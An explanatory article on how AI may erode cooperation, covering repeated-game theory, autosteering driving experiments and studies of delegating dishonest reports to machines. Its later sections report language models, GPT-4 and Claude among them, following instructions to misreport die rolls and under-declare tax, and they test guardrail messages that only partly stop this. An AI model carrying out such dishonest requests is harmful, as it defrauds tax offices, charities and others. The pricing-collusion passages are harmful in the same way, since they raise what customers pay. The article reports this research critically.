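# How AI systems might undermine cooperation among people and institutions

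## What cooperation depends on, and where AI can change it

Cooperation means giving something up or taking a risk in a way that benefits others, in an arrangement where everyone gains if everyone does so. Households, firms, courts, volunteer software projects and arms-control treaties depend on it. Most of the terms used to study it come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Researchers have tested the theory in laboratory experiments for decades.

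AI now plays a part in many of these arrangements. People use it as a tool, take its advice and let it act for them. The worry is that people, and the institutions they run, then cooperate less with one another. How well AI systems cooperate among themselves matters here only where it affects people.

### Four people and a kitchen

Suppose four people share a flat. Cleaning the kitchen takes 20 points of effort and gives each of the four 10 points of benefit. Whoever cleans loses 10 points overall, so each flatmate does better by leaving the job to the others. Yet if all four clean once in the same week, each gets 40 points of benefit for 20 points of effort, which leaves everyone 20 points better off than if nobody had cleaned.

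This is a social dilemma, in which each person gains by defecting but everyone is worse off if all defect. Defecting means benefiting from others' cooperation without doing one's own part, here by cooking in a kitchen that the others keep clean. The clean kitchen is a public good, something that takes effort or resources from its contributors and benefits everyone, including those who gave nothing.

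Flatmates often cooperate anyway, in large part because of reciprocity. They answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so one cleans this week because the other cleaned last week, and stops if the other stops. Taking turns is a common form of reciprocity, whether people are washing dishes or driving on a road with room for one car. Flatmates may also trust each other, which means relying on someone without checking what they do. A trustworthy flatmate does the job even when skipping it would benefit them.

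People also trust strangers in this way. In *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), Kuipers gives the example of a driver who goes through a green light without slowing down, confident that the cross traffic will stop at the red. Cooperating often makes people vulnerable like this, and Kuipers argues that exploiting this vulnerability harms more than the immediate victim, because it makes partners less willing to cooperate later.

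### When cooperation pays

With only two flatmates, the dilemma becomes the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of the field. Each flatmate chooses to cooperate or defect, and there are four possible payoffs. If both cooperate, each gets R (reward), and if both defect, each gets P (punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Because T > R > P > S, defecting in a single round gives a higher payoff whatever the other does.

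Most dealings between people last more than one round. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight of the next round compared with the present one. It is lower when people are impatient or when the relationship may end soon. Let q be the detection probability, the chance that the other player notices a defection in a given round and knows who did it. Both players start by cooperating. If one defects, that player keeps defecting until the other notices, and then both defect for ever.

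Cooperating for ever is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

Call the value of defecting V. The defector takes T now. In the next round, with probability q, the other has noticed and the defector gets P for ever. With probability 1 − q nobody has noticed and the defector stands exactly where they stood before. So

V = T + δ [ q · P / (1 − δ) + (1 − q) · V ].

Cooperation pays when R / (1 − δ) is at least as large as V. Solving for q gives

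q ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ) / ( δ(R − P) ).

The top of the fraction contains the gain from defecting, T − R, and the bottom contains what a defector later loses in every round, R − P. If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.8, then q must be at least (2 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 2) = 0.25. Cooperation is worth 15 points in total. If the other player notices only one defection in ten, defecting is worth about 19 points and cooperation collapses. Defecting is worth less than 12 points if the other player notices half of the defections.

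When the other player notices every defection, q = 1 and the condition reduces to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.5 with these payoffs. If players give the future less weight than that, cooperation cannot last even with perfect monitoring. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) compared this textbook condition with the behaviour of 2,415 people in experiments from 15 papers, all with perfect monitoring. By the seventh game, when participants had some experience, 49% cooperated in the opening round where the theory allows cooperation to last, against 14% where it does not. Cooperation therefore mostly dies out when the condition fails, but meeting the condition does not ensure cooperation, since about half of the participants still defect.

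Low values of q are harder to judge from laboratory experiments. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that people kept cooperating even when they saw a noisy version of each other's choices, by being more lenient than the players in the formula, who never forgive. But in the version of the experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, the signal was right nine times out of ten, far above 0.25. Cooperation could also look like defection, as well as the reverse, whereas in practice the error often runs in only one direction. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) models a population in which defection can pass for cooperation. Cooperation there becomes harder to maintain as defection becomes harder to see, although members who accept a loss to punish defectors can help to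 sustain it.

A more general theorem in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) allows each player a different detection probability. The paper applies the theorem to real problems but has no measurements of δ or the detection probabilities, and such measurements are missing almost everywhere outside the laboratory. The formula can therefore show the direction of a change's effect, but rarely its size.

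### Five things AI can alter

AI can change the gain from defecting, the chance of being caught, what people and institutions believe about each other, how much cooperation depends on expecting to deal with each other again, and how hard signals are to produce.

The gain from defecting rises when AI removes the effort that used to discourage selfish behavior. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. People could always have done this by telephone, but hardly anyone did because it wasn't worth an afternoon of calls. In the formula, raising T from 5 to 6 raises the necessary detection probability from 0.25 to 0.375. The gain from breaking an agreement may be much larger between rival companies or states.

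The chance of being caught falls when people cannot tell a machine's work from a person's, or real evidence from fabricated evidence. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI could also monitor agreements. If monitoring raises the chance of being caught above the threshold needed for cooperation, cooperation becomes possible where it was not.

The formula leaves out beliefs about others because it assumes that each player expects the other to start by cooperating. Real people are unsure, which makes S matter. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* calls T − R greed and P − S fear. Fear can determine whether cooperating is the better bet. In an example with the payoffs above, every defection comes to light, and the other player either cooperates until someone defects or always defects. If S = 0, cooperating is the better bet when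 the chance of meeting a cooperator is at least one in seven. If S = −5, the chance has to be at least one in two. Dal Bó and Fréchette also found in their data that people cooperate less when the loss from being the only cooperator is larger, even where the textbook condition is unchanged.

AI can therefore reduce cooperation if people believe it has made others less cooperative, even when it hasn't. An experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, which Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) discuss in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, comes close to showing this. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared once participants learned that their partner was a bot.

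Cooperation also depends on a shared future. People invest in a relationship when they expect to want something from it later, which δ partly captures. If δ drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the detection probability needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.25 to 0.67. Experienced players respond strongly to such changes. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that by the fifteenth game, about 20% of players cooperate in the first round when another round is unlikely (δ near 0.1), and about 81% do when it is very likely (δ near 0.9).

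A chatbot that answers questions at any hour may make colleagues need each other less. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) had 248 office and other knowledge workers read short scenarios about work tasks, some with AI and some without, and say how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help afterwards. Participants said they would be less likely to ask after working with AI, especially for brainstorming. A plausible reason is that using a chatbot does not leave them owing a favour, but owing each other favours is part of what ties colleagues together. The study measured intentions in imagined situations, so it cannot show that anyone stopped asking. Asking less often is also not a form of defection, since a worker who no longer needs help with a spreadsheet harms nobody and may spare a colleague an interruption. Any loss would come later, when the two need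 each other's help with something the chatbot cannot do and have no history of relying on each other.

People choose partners based on what they can see, so it matters whether signals are hard to fake. A costly signal is an act that is informative because it is harder for those who lack the quality it shows. A long record of detailed customer reviews used to be such a signal, because an honest seller's customers wrote them while a dishonest seller had to invent them one by one. Once a language model can write a hundred plausible reviews in a minute, genuine reviews no longer set an honest seller apart. Buyers must then check sellers in other ways, take the risk, or not buy.

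### Trust as reduced monitoring

People trust each other because checking takes time. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, build on this idea by defining trust as monitoring someone less, which an observer can measure. This definition separates trust from cooperation, which many earlier models had treated as the same thing. A person can cooperate while checking everything their partner does, or trust a partner who is cheating.

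Their simulations put several strategies into competition. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so it has to check that move in every round, which reduces its payoff. A trusting strategy starts the same way, but once it has seen enough cooperation, it keeps cooperating and checks only with probability p in each round. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. Another strategy exploits this trust by cooperating until the partner stops checking every round and defecting from then on. For this exploiter, the detection probability q equals p. When p is 0.25, a check exposes it after four rounds of defection on average, and when p is 0.04, after 25.

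Trust survived in the simulations despite the exploiters, and in the prisoner's dilemma it raised overall cooperation. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) had reported a similar benefit across a wide range of checking costs. But more trust did not always increase cooperation. When Perret and colleagues lowered p from 0.25 to 0.04, cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma, although it rose in games where the temptation to defect is weaker.

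Perret and colleagues expect fake reviews to make checking on partners harder, and in their prisoner's dilemma model, unconditional defection is the most common strategy when checking is hard enough. But easy, constant surveillance by AI doesn't necessarily help cooperation, because partners sometimes defect by accident. A tit-for-tat player notices every defection and retaliates, so a single mistake can set off a long run of mutual defection. A trusting player often misses the mistake and keeps cooperating.

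### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort the ways interaction can go wrong into three kinds. Miscoordination is a failure to work together despite having the same goal. In one of their tests, a language model trained on American driving rules and another trained on Indian rules had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations because one yielded to the right and the other to the left. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among parties who have different goals but could all do better by cooperating. Examples include wars, lawsuits, and social dilemmas such as overfishing. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually in secret and at someone else's expense.

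Their report is mainly about AI agents, programs that pursue goals with some independence, and what happens when many of them interact. The categories also apply to people, but the evidence might not. If two models fail to cooperate in a simulation, that does not show that using such models would make two people cooperate less. Most of what people fear when they say that AI undermines cooperation belongs under conflict, because each side could gain from cooperating and AI makes that harder.

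Collusion needs separate treatment because it is itself a form of cooperation. Two petrol stations on the same street face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would earn more by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does than if both do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) applies the same repeated-game calculation to sellers who keep prices high, including a probability that an undercut is detected, and finds the same trade-off between a quick gain and later punishment. If competitors let shared software set their prices, the software can detect every price cut and respond at once, which raises q in the calculation above. The sellers then cooperate better, and their customers pay higher prices.

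German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite research showing that margins rose by 28% in local markets with only two stations. This is a harm and a matter for competition authorities, but it is not evidence that the sellers cooperated less. By the same logic, an AI tool that broke up a cartel would reduce cooperation and leave the public better off.

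### The comparison that counts

A case shows that AI undermines cooperation only if people cooperate less than they would in the same situation without AI. People left shared kitchens dirty, padded their references and broke treaties before AI chatbots existed, so a high rate of defection among people who use AI doesn't show that AI undermines cooperation unless it is compared with the rate among similar people who don't use it.

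Theorists can use a model to compare cooperation with and without AI. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models a joint project in which each participant may do the work, do nothing, or let generative AI do it, and compares the outcome with that of a baseline game with only the first two options. Experimenters can randomly assign people to work with or without AI. They can also separate the effects of what a machine does from the effects of what people believe about it, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did by telling some participants the truth about their partner and others a falsehood.

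Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot observe the same period both with and without a tool. They have to compare the time before the tool arrived with the time after, or places that adopted it with places that did not, and in either case something else may have changed.

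## Driver assistance and the loss of turn-taking

Two drivers who meet on a road with room for one car have to settle who pulls over. If neither does, they crash. Drivers who meet often can take turns pulling over, and many do so without discussing it. Each can see what the other did, so a driver who skips a turn will almost certainly be noticed, and the danger of a crash gives both a reason to reach some arrangement.

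Many cars can now brake or steer by themselves to avoid a collision. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested whether this changes how drivers treat each other. They randomly assigned pairs of drivers to different kinds of assistance or to none, which allowed a comparison that is often missing outside the laboratory. The assistance, which the researchers call a simple form of AI, reacted when another car came within a set distance, so the results do not depend on sophisticated AI.

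### Robot cars on a single road

The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put them into 150 pairs. Each person used a web browser at home to drive a robot car about six centimetres long, watching the view from a camera on the car. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single road in a miniature landscape and drove towards each other. Each pair played ten rounds.

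A driver's bonus started at $1.50 in every round and fell by about five cents a second until the car reached the far end. Drivers who crashed or took longer than 30 seconds got nothing for that round. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%, so drivers who gave way took longer and earned less.

In the manual condition, drivers got a warning when they came close to the other car and had to avoid a collision themselves. With autobraking, the car also stopped once at a fixed distance, but the drivers still had to work out who would go round whom. With autosteering, a car whose driver kept going after the warning swerved off the road by itself, so two drivers who both held their course passed each other safely, with both cars off the road. Some pairs had both autobraking and autosteering. Both drivers in a pair always had the same equipment, and both knew it.

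Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Each message appeared over the sender's car, and the other driver could read it only while that car was in view.

### How autosteering changes the payoffs

Game theorists call this the chicken game. Let b be the value of driving the whole road unobstructed, c the loss from swerving by hand, and c* the loss when the machine swerves. With b = 10, c = 4 and c* = 3, a driver's payoffs are as follows.

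| Your choice | The other goes straight | The other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, manual car | 0 | b = 10 |
| Go straight, autosteering | b − c* = 7 | b = 10 |
| Swerve, either car | b − c = 6 | b − c = 6 |

In a manual car, the better choice depends on what the other driver does. If the other driver goes straight, swerving gives 6 and going straight gives 0. If the other driver swerves, going straight gives 10 and swerving gives 6. Drivers who take turns going straight get 10 and 6 in alternate rounds, an average of 8.

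Autosteering changes only the outcome when both drivers go straight, giving each 7 instead of 0. Going straight is now better whatever the other driver does, because it yields 7 rather than 6 if the other goes straight and 10 rather than 6 if the other does not. Two drivers who reason this way each get 7 in every round, although they would still average 8 by taking turns.

Shirado and colleagues say that autosteering turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, but the table does not quite fit that label. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect (R > P). If swerving counts as cooperating, R is 6 here and P is 7, so two drivers who always swerve do worse than two who never do. The pair's combined score is highest when exactly one driver swerves. Compared with both leaving the steering to the machines, the driver who swerves loses 1 point and the other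 gains 3. The game is a social dilemma only if cooperating means taking turns over several rounds.

Even that depends on c*. Taking turns gives an average of b − c/2 and going straight gives b − c*, so turn-taking is better only when c* is greater than c/2, which is 2 in this example. If the machine swerves so efficiently that c* is 1, each driver gets 9 by going straight every time. That is one point more per round than the average from taking turns, so the drivers lose nothing when they stop taking turns.

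When c* is 3, turn-taking can survive in theory if the drivers expect to keep meeting. A driver whose turn it is to swerve gives up 1 point now to gain 3 in the next round, which is worthwhile if δ, the weight of the next round, is at least one third. But if both drivers know which round is the last, neither has a reason to swerve in it, which removes the reason to swerve in the round before, and so on back to the first. Turn-taking in manual cars does not break down this way, because swerving is the better reply to an oncoming car even in the last round.

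### What the drivers did

The researchers counted a round as turn-taking if it belonged to a sequence in which the drivers alternated, either every round or every two rounds. The percentages below are shares of all rounds.

| Assistance | One driver gave way, no messages | Turn-taking, no messages | Turn-taking, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Autobraking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
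| Autosteering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Autobraking and autosteering | similar to autobraking | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Autobraking seems to have helped turn-taking by giving people time. Turn-taking starts when one driver swerves early enough for the other to notice and stay on the road. With autosteering, people drove towards each other faster, and even the driver who swerved first often did so too late to help the other.

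Messages mattered more for the next step, when the other driver returned the favour. Drivers sent at least one message 42.3% of the time in manual cars and 15.3% of the time with autosteering. The autosteered cars passed each other so quickly that a message reached the other driver only 5.3% of the time.

Each condition had only 15 pairs, who played 150 rounds in total. Without messages, manual drivers took turns in just 8 of those rounds, so there was little turn-taking for autosteering to remove. The loss is much clearer with messages, where turn-taking fell from 37 rounds with manual driving to none with autosteering, although a few pairs who got on well could account for many of the 37.

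Shirado and colleagues also report that autosteering made people self-centred. They scored each driver's behaviour by how much it benefited the driver and how much it benefited the other person. The share of purely self-interested behaviour rose from 14.4% to 88.0% without messages and from 13.0% to 70.7% with them. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they mostly reflect how often people used the system. When the machine did the swerving, the researchers gave the driver no credit for helping the other person, since the driver had not intended to help. Drivers left the swerving to the machine 88.3% of the time without messages and 71.0% with them, almost exactly the shares scored as self-interested.

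### Support or replacement

The researchers attribute the difference between the two kinds of assistance to how each affects the driver's decision. Autobraking supports the decision by giving the driver more time to make it, while autosteering replaces it. This explanation is plausible, but autosteering also changed the payoffs, which alone could have ended the turn-taking.

The pairs with both systems help separate these explanations. Their cars first stopped, then crept forward at a quarter of their speed and swerved, which made the automatic manoeuvre slower than swerving by hand. In the table, c* was greater than c. If c* is 5, two drivers who go straight get 5 each, while swerving still gives 6 and turn-taking still averages 8. These drivers therefore had a financial reason to take turns. Without messages, they gave way about as often as drivers with autobraking alone, but with messages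 they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% in manual cars.

Shirado and colleagues suggest that people who know the machine will prevent a crash stop seeing the road as a problem they share with the other driver. This is the paper's best evidence for an effect beyond the payoffs, but it is not conclusive, because the payoffs also gave drivers less reason to work out an arrangement. When the other driver went straight, going straight too scored 1 point less than swerving, compared with 6 points less in a manual car.

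In slides from a talk, *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, Shirado (2025) describes such drivers as coordinating successfully without any willingness to coordinate. The same group has since tested whether AI can bring people together by suggesting messages to them.

### Switching the assistance off

In a separate experiment, 60 of the 300 participants could all send messages, and their equipment changed after the fifth round. Fifteen pairs started with manual cars and then got autosteering. They immediately gave way less, drove faster and sent fewer messages.

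The other 15 pairs started with autosteering and then had to drive manually. After the switch, they did not give way significantly more often than the researchers would have expected if the autosteering had stayed on (P = 0.826). The paper concludes that the harm to reciprocity persists after the assistance ends.

Five rounds amount to at most two and a half minutes of driving, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts for an hour, let alone years. With 15 pairs, it could also have missed a moderate recovery. These pairs had never driven manually together before, so they had no habit of taking turns to lose. The experiment shows that they were slow to build one. To find out whether assistance destroys an existing habit, researchers would need pairs who learn to take turns, then get autosteering, then drive without it again.

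### Real and virtual cars

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared the robot cars with virtual cars on a simulated road. 120 pairs of participants played the same ten-round game, with or without autosteering and with or without the two messages. All participants knew whether their cars were real.

Without autosteering, drivers who could send messages took turns in 24.7% of rounds with real cars and 17.3% with virtual ones. When they couldn't send messages, they took turns less often with real cars (4.7%) than with virtual ones (15.3%). These drivers crashed more often in the virtual setting, whether or not they could send messages.

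None of the 60 pairs with autosteering took turns in any version, over 600 rounds in total. One driver with autosteering said afterwards that they weren't "really concerned about the other driver", whereas drivers without it sometimes described the pair as "we".

This replication is only partly independent. The results for real cars are almost identical to those from 2023, and the researchers registered their plan for that experiment in 2022, so some or all of the real-car data may come from the same sessions. The new evidence comes from the virtual cars, which make it unlikely that the result was peculiar to the robots, but the same group ran both experiments with the same game.

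### What the drivers gained

Drivers earned more money with autosteering. In the 2023 experiment, drivers with autosteering and messages earned $0.654 a round, compared with $0.558 for manual drivers with messages. They also earned more than drivers in the other conditions who managed to take turns. This suggests that c* was below c/2, where drivers lose no money by giving up turn-taking. A driver who gives way manually has to leave the road early, whereas autosteering swerves only at the last moment and the driver can steer straight back. The earnings do not measure c* directly, though, because people also drove faster with autosteering and the payoff table leaves out speed.

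If turn-taking no longer makes anyone better off, a driver who stops giving way isn't defecting. Shirado and colleagues still see a loss, and describe the 14.7% in earnings that manual drivers gave up as a surcharge for the opportunity to reciprocate. But the researchers assigned the cars, so manual drivers did not choose to give up that money. Drivers were more satisfied with partners who gave way to them, regardless of earnings, so they probably valued the courtesy for its own sake. Yet drivers with autosteering were not measurably less satisfied with each other. The more serious concern is that people might get used to going straight and keep doing it where turn-taking still makes them better off. The evidence for this comes from the pairs with both systems and from the few minutes after the switch-off.

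Manual drivers without messages crashed in 10.7% of rounds. Autosteering ended turn-taking but reduced crashes significantly, although cars could still hit each other from the side when returning to the road. Autobraking encouraged people to give way but did not reduce crashes significantly. Combining the two systems ruled out head-on crashes and left people willing to give way, but it made journeys slower than manual driving. On a real road, most people would accept less turn-taking in exchange for fewer crashes.

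A crash in the experiment cost at most $1.50 and hurt nobody. Few drivers would steer a real car at oncoming traffic just because an emergency system would probably swerve in time, and the researchers expect people to rely less on a system that makes mistakes. Each participant also met the same partner ten times in a row, which is more like sharing a lane with neighbours than driving on a motorway. Motorway drivers rarely meet again, so courtesy there has to depend on a general expectation that other people will be courteous too.

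### Machines that give way

The autosteering system had no rule for taking turns, but engineers could write one. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) examines how people solve a similar problem. In each trial, one participant controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle, and both wanted to cross an intersection first. Participants earned points for passing first and lost points for changing speed or colliding. The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters among 96 people and extracted the norms of successful coordination for AI to follow. A car that followed such norms might give way when a person would expect it to. Its owner might then become more considerate, or might simply leave consideration to the car.

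Owners could also choose the rules themselves, and there is evidence that they would choose generously. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) found that people program vehicles to be more cooperative than they are when they drive themselves. The study involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

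Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment. Ninety-six Americans played a social dilemma in groups of four, each deciding whether to run the air conditioning when their car came to a stop. Leaving it off was less comfortable but saved energy, which was better for everyone. Half decided on the spot, and the other half programmed the car's behaviour in advance. Over ten rounds, those who programmed the car were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off.

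Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* summarises four more experiments that tested the explanation and its limits. People who programmed their cars paid less attention to the immediate reward, and this made them more cooperative. The effect remained when they could reprogram the car during the game, and it also appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars. Participants adjusted their programs to how others had behaved rather than cooperating blindly. Gratch explained in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected programming to make people more selfish, because earlier research suggested that acting through a human intermediary has that effect.

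These findings are compatible with the driving experiments. De Melo and colleagues changed when people made the decision but not the payoffs, so participants still had to choose between their own comfort and the common good. Autosteering made that choice unnecessary and removed the penalty for ignoring the other driver. A car that let its owner decide in advance to give way every second time would combine the two arrangements, but neither group tested one. In practice, the manufacturer may make the decision instead of the owner, in which case the experiments on programming provide little evidence about what the car will do.

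Later studies found similar results. In *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, people cooperated more when they programmed a vehicle in advance than when they interacted directly. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, participants faced a shared risk that they could reduce by contributing to a common effort. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when their members delegated the decisions to artificial agents. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with agents, and participants wrongly believed that the agents would contribute less than people. Delegation can also make people more willing to cheat, so the benefit may depend on what they delegate.

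## Cheating by instructing a machine

Tax offices, insurers and employers rely on people to report facts that are hard to check. A tax office rarely knows how much cash a plumber earned last year, and an insurer seldom sees the contents of a suitcase before someone loses it. Honest reporting is a form of cooperation, because each person could gain by misstating their figures, but if everyone did so, taxes and premiums would rise for all.

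Audits and fines protect these systems, and so does the discomfort most people feel when they lie. This discomfort is the moral cost of cheating. Suppose a false tax return saves someone an amount g. With probability q, the tax office detects it, collects the missing tax and adds a fine F. Let m be the moral cost, expressed as the sum of money that would just make up for it. Cheating is worthwhile if

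(1 − q)g − qF > m.

If g and F are both $350 and the tax office detects 2% of false returns, the expected gain from cheating is $336. A person with a moral cost of $400 files an honest return. If something lowers that cost to $200, the same person cheats, although the tax and the risk are unchanged. To deter this person by enforcement alone, the tax office would have to detect more than 21% of false returns.

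In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find it morally easier to lie in a report when they delegate it to a machine. They ran 13 experiments, grouped into four main studies. They expected that a person might find it easier to hint at a lie than to tell one, and that a machine might carry out an order that a human assistant would refuse.

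### Rules, training data and a dial

Participants in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results. For each roll, they earned one cent per point reported, from 1 to 6. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so reporting honestly earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Researchers have used versions of this task in hundreds of studies, and behaviour in it predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling. People tend to be more honest when the die appears on a screen than when they roll a real one in private.

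Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What the participant decided | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each of the ten reports | about 95% |
| A program following explicit rules | Which number to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Which of three datasets to use: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | about 50% |
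| A program with a goal | Where to set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In the first study, with 597 participants, those in the three delegation groups had to use the program. In the second, with 801, people in these groups could choose whether to use it, and those who did were honest about as often as those required to use it in the first study.

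The 15% figure needs care because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would be honest 14% of the time. But random choice does not explain how far people turned it. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial turned it all the way to profit, whereas only one in six would have done so if they had chosen randomly among the six dishonest positions. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

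### Plausible deniability

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability, meaning that people can tell others or themselves that they never asked for the lie. A participant who writes a rule that changes every 2 to a 6 has spelled out the lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit has only named a goal and left the program to work out how to reach it. Agne Kajackaite, a behavioural economist who was not involved in the research, gives a similar explanation in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*. She says that lying damages people's self-image, and that nudging someone else towards a lie may damage it less.

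Commercial software offers similar deniability. Köbis and colleagues mention profit-maximising ride-hailing algorithms that prompted drivers to relocate, creating artificial shortages that raised fares. They also mention a writing tool that turned users' vague guidance into reviews with specific but false claims.

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer, which fits this explanation. Other results fit less well. The researchers had not expected honesty to drop from 95% to 75% even with explicit rules, which leave no room for denial. They had expected more people to delegate when the instructions were vague, but about half did so whatever the interface. Participants' reports of how guilty and how responsible they felt showed no clear pattern. The experiments show that the interface has a large effect on honesty, but they don't show that deniability is the main reason.

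The drop with explicit rules also contrasts with the experiments by de Melo and colleagues, in which people who programmed a car in advance were more considerate than people who decided on the spot. One difference is that selfish choices in those experiments left other participants worse off. In the die-roll task, only the researchers lost money, so the task measures honesty more directly than cooperation.

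### Human agents and language models

People now mostly instruct AI in ordinary language, as they would instruct a person. In the third study, 390 participants each wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a chatbot on how to report the ten rolls. Participants said they had intended about a quarter of the instructions to ask for some cheating, which is close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. Independent readers put the share at 40%. Participants did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to (P = 0.12).

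The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing cost them money. Both kinds of agent nearly always followed honest instructions. When the writer wanted ten sixes, the human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 did so 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for machines and GPT-4 received those meant for people, so the wording did not cause it.

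In a further test with the 55 machine instructions for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied in 98% of cases, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied in 79%.

Those 55 instructions came from about 14% of the participants. If 14 in every 100 people ask their agent to cheat fully, human agents who comply 42% of the time would produce about 6 completely false reports, and a machine that complies 93% of the time would produce about 13. The number of completely false reports would roughly double without anyone becoming more dishonest.

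This applies only where people now rely on a human agent who could refuse, such as an accountant or an assistant who files expense claims. For people who fill in their own forms, the question is whether they would ask a machine to tell a lie that they would not tell on their own, and the evidence on that comes mainly from the first two studies. The human agents studied were also strangers doing one short task. An accountant may be more reluctant to cheat because they could lose their licence, or less reluctant because they want to keep a client.

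### Under-reporting income

The fourth study used a tax game in which cheating meant less money for a charity. The 695 participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income, on which they owed a 35% tax. The tax went to the Red Cross, which most of them strongly supported. As before, each participant wrote instructions for a human and for a machine.

This time participants did want slightly more cheating from machines than from humans. On average, they later said they had intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. Köbis and colleagues point out that even two percentage points would matter to a tax office. However, independent readers saw no difference between the instructions written for machines and those written for humans.

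About one instruction in ten asked the agent to declare no income. Scientific American reports that one participant wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income."

| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

Machines were far more likely than people to do exactly what the writer wanted, but they were fully honest just as often. Many people settled on a partial lie, while machines were almost always either fully honest or fully dishonest. In this task, human reluctance reduced the size of the lies more than their number. A tax office would still collect more from partial lies than from full ones, because someone who declares half their income pays half the tax.

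### Telling the model not to cheat

The researchers also tested three guardrails, which were short messages meant to stop a model from complying with dishonest requests. A general message reminded the model that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. A specific one added that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The third banned misreporting die rolls under any circumstances. The researchers put each message either at the end of the user's request or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model and users do not see.

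The ban at the end of the user's request worked best. GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the six combinations of message and placement, but the three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the ban was at the end of the request. In the tax game, any of the three messages at the end of the request made all models except Llama 3.3 mostly honest. The specific message had no clear effect when it was in the system prompt.

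Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging, because nobody can write a separate ban for every kind of lie, and a user who wants to cheat will not add one. The problem is serious for a general chatbot but less so for a company that sells tax or expense software. Such a company knows what its customers will report and could attach the ban to each request automatically, as the researchers did. Customers could still switch to a chatbot without the ban, but having to look for one would make their dishonesty harder to deny.

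### Would newer models comply?

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of these experiments with current models. Several studies have tested newer models on other kinds of wrongdoing, with mixed results.

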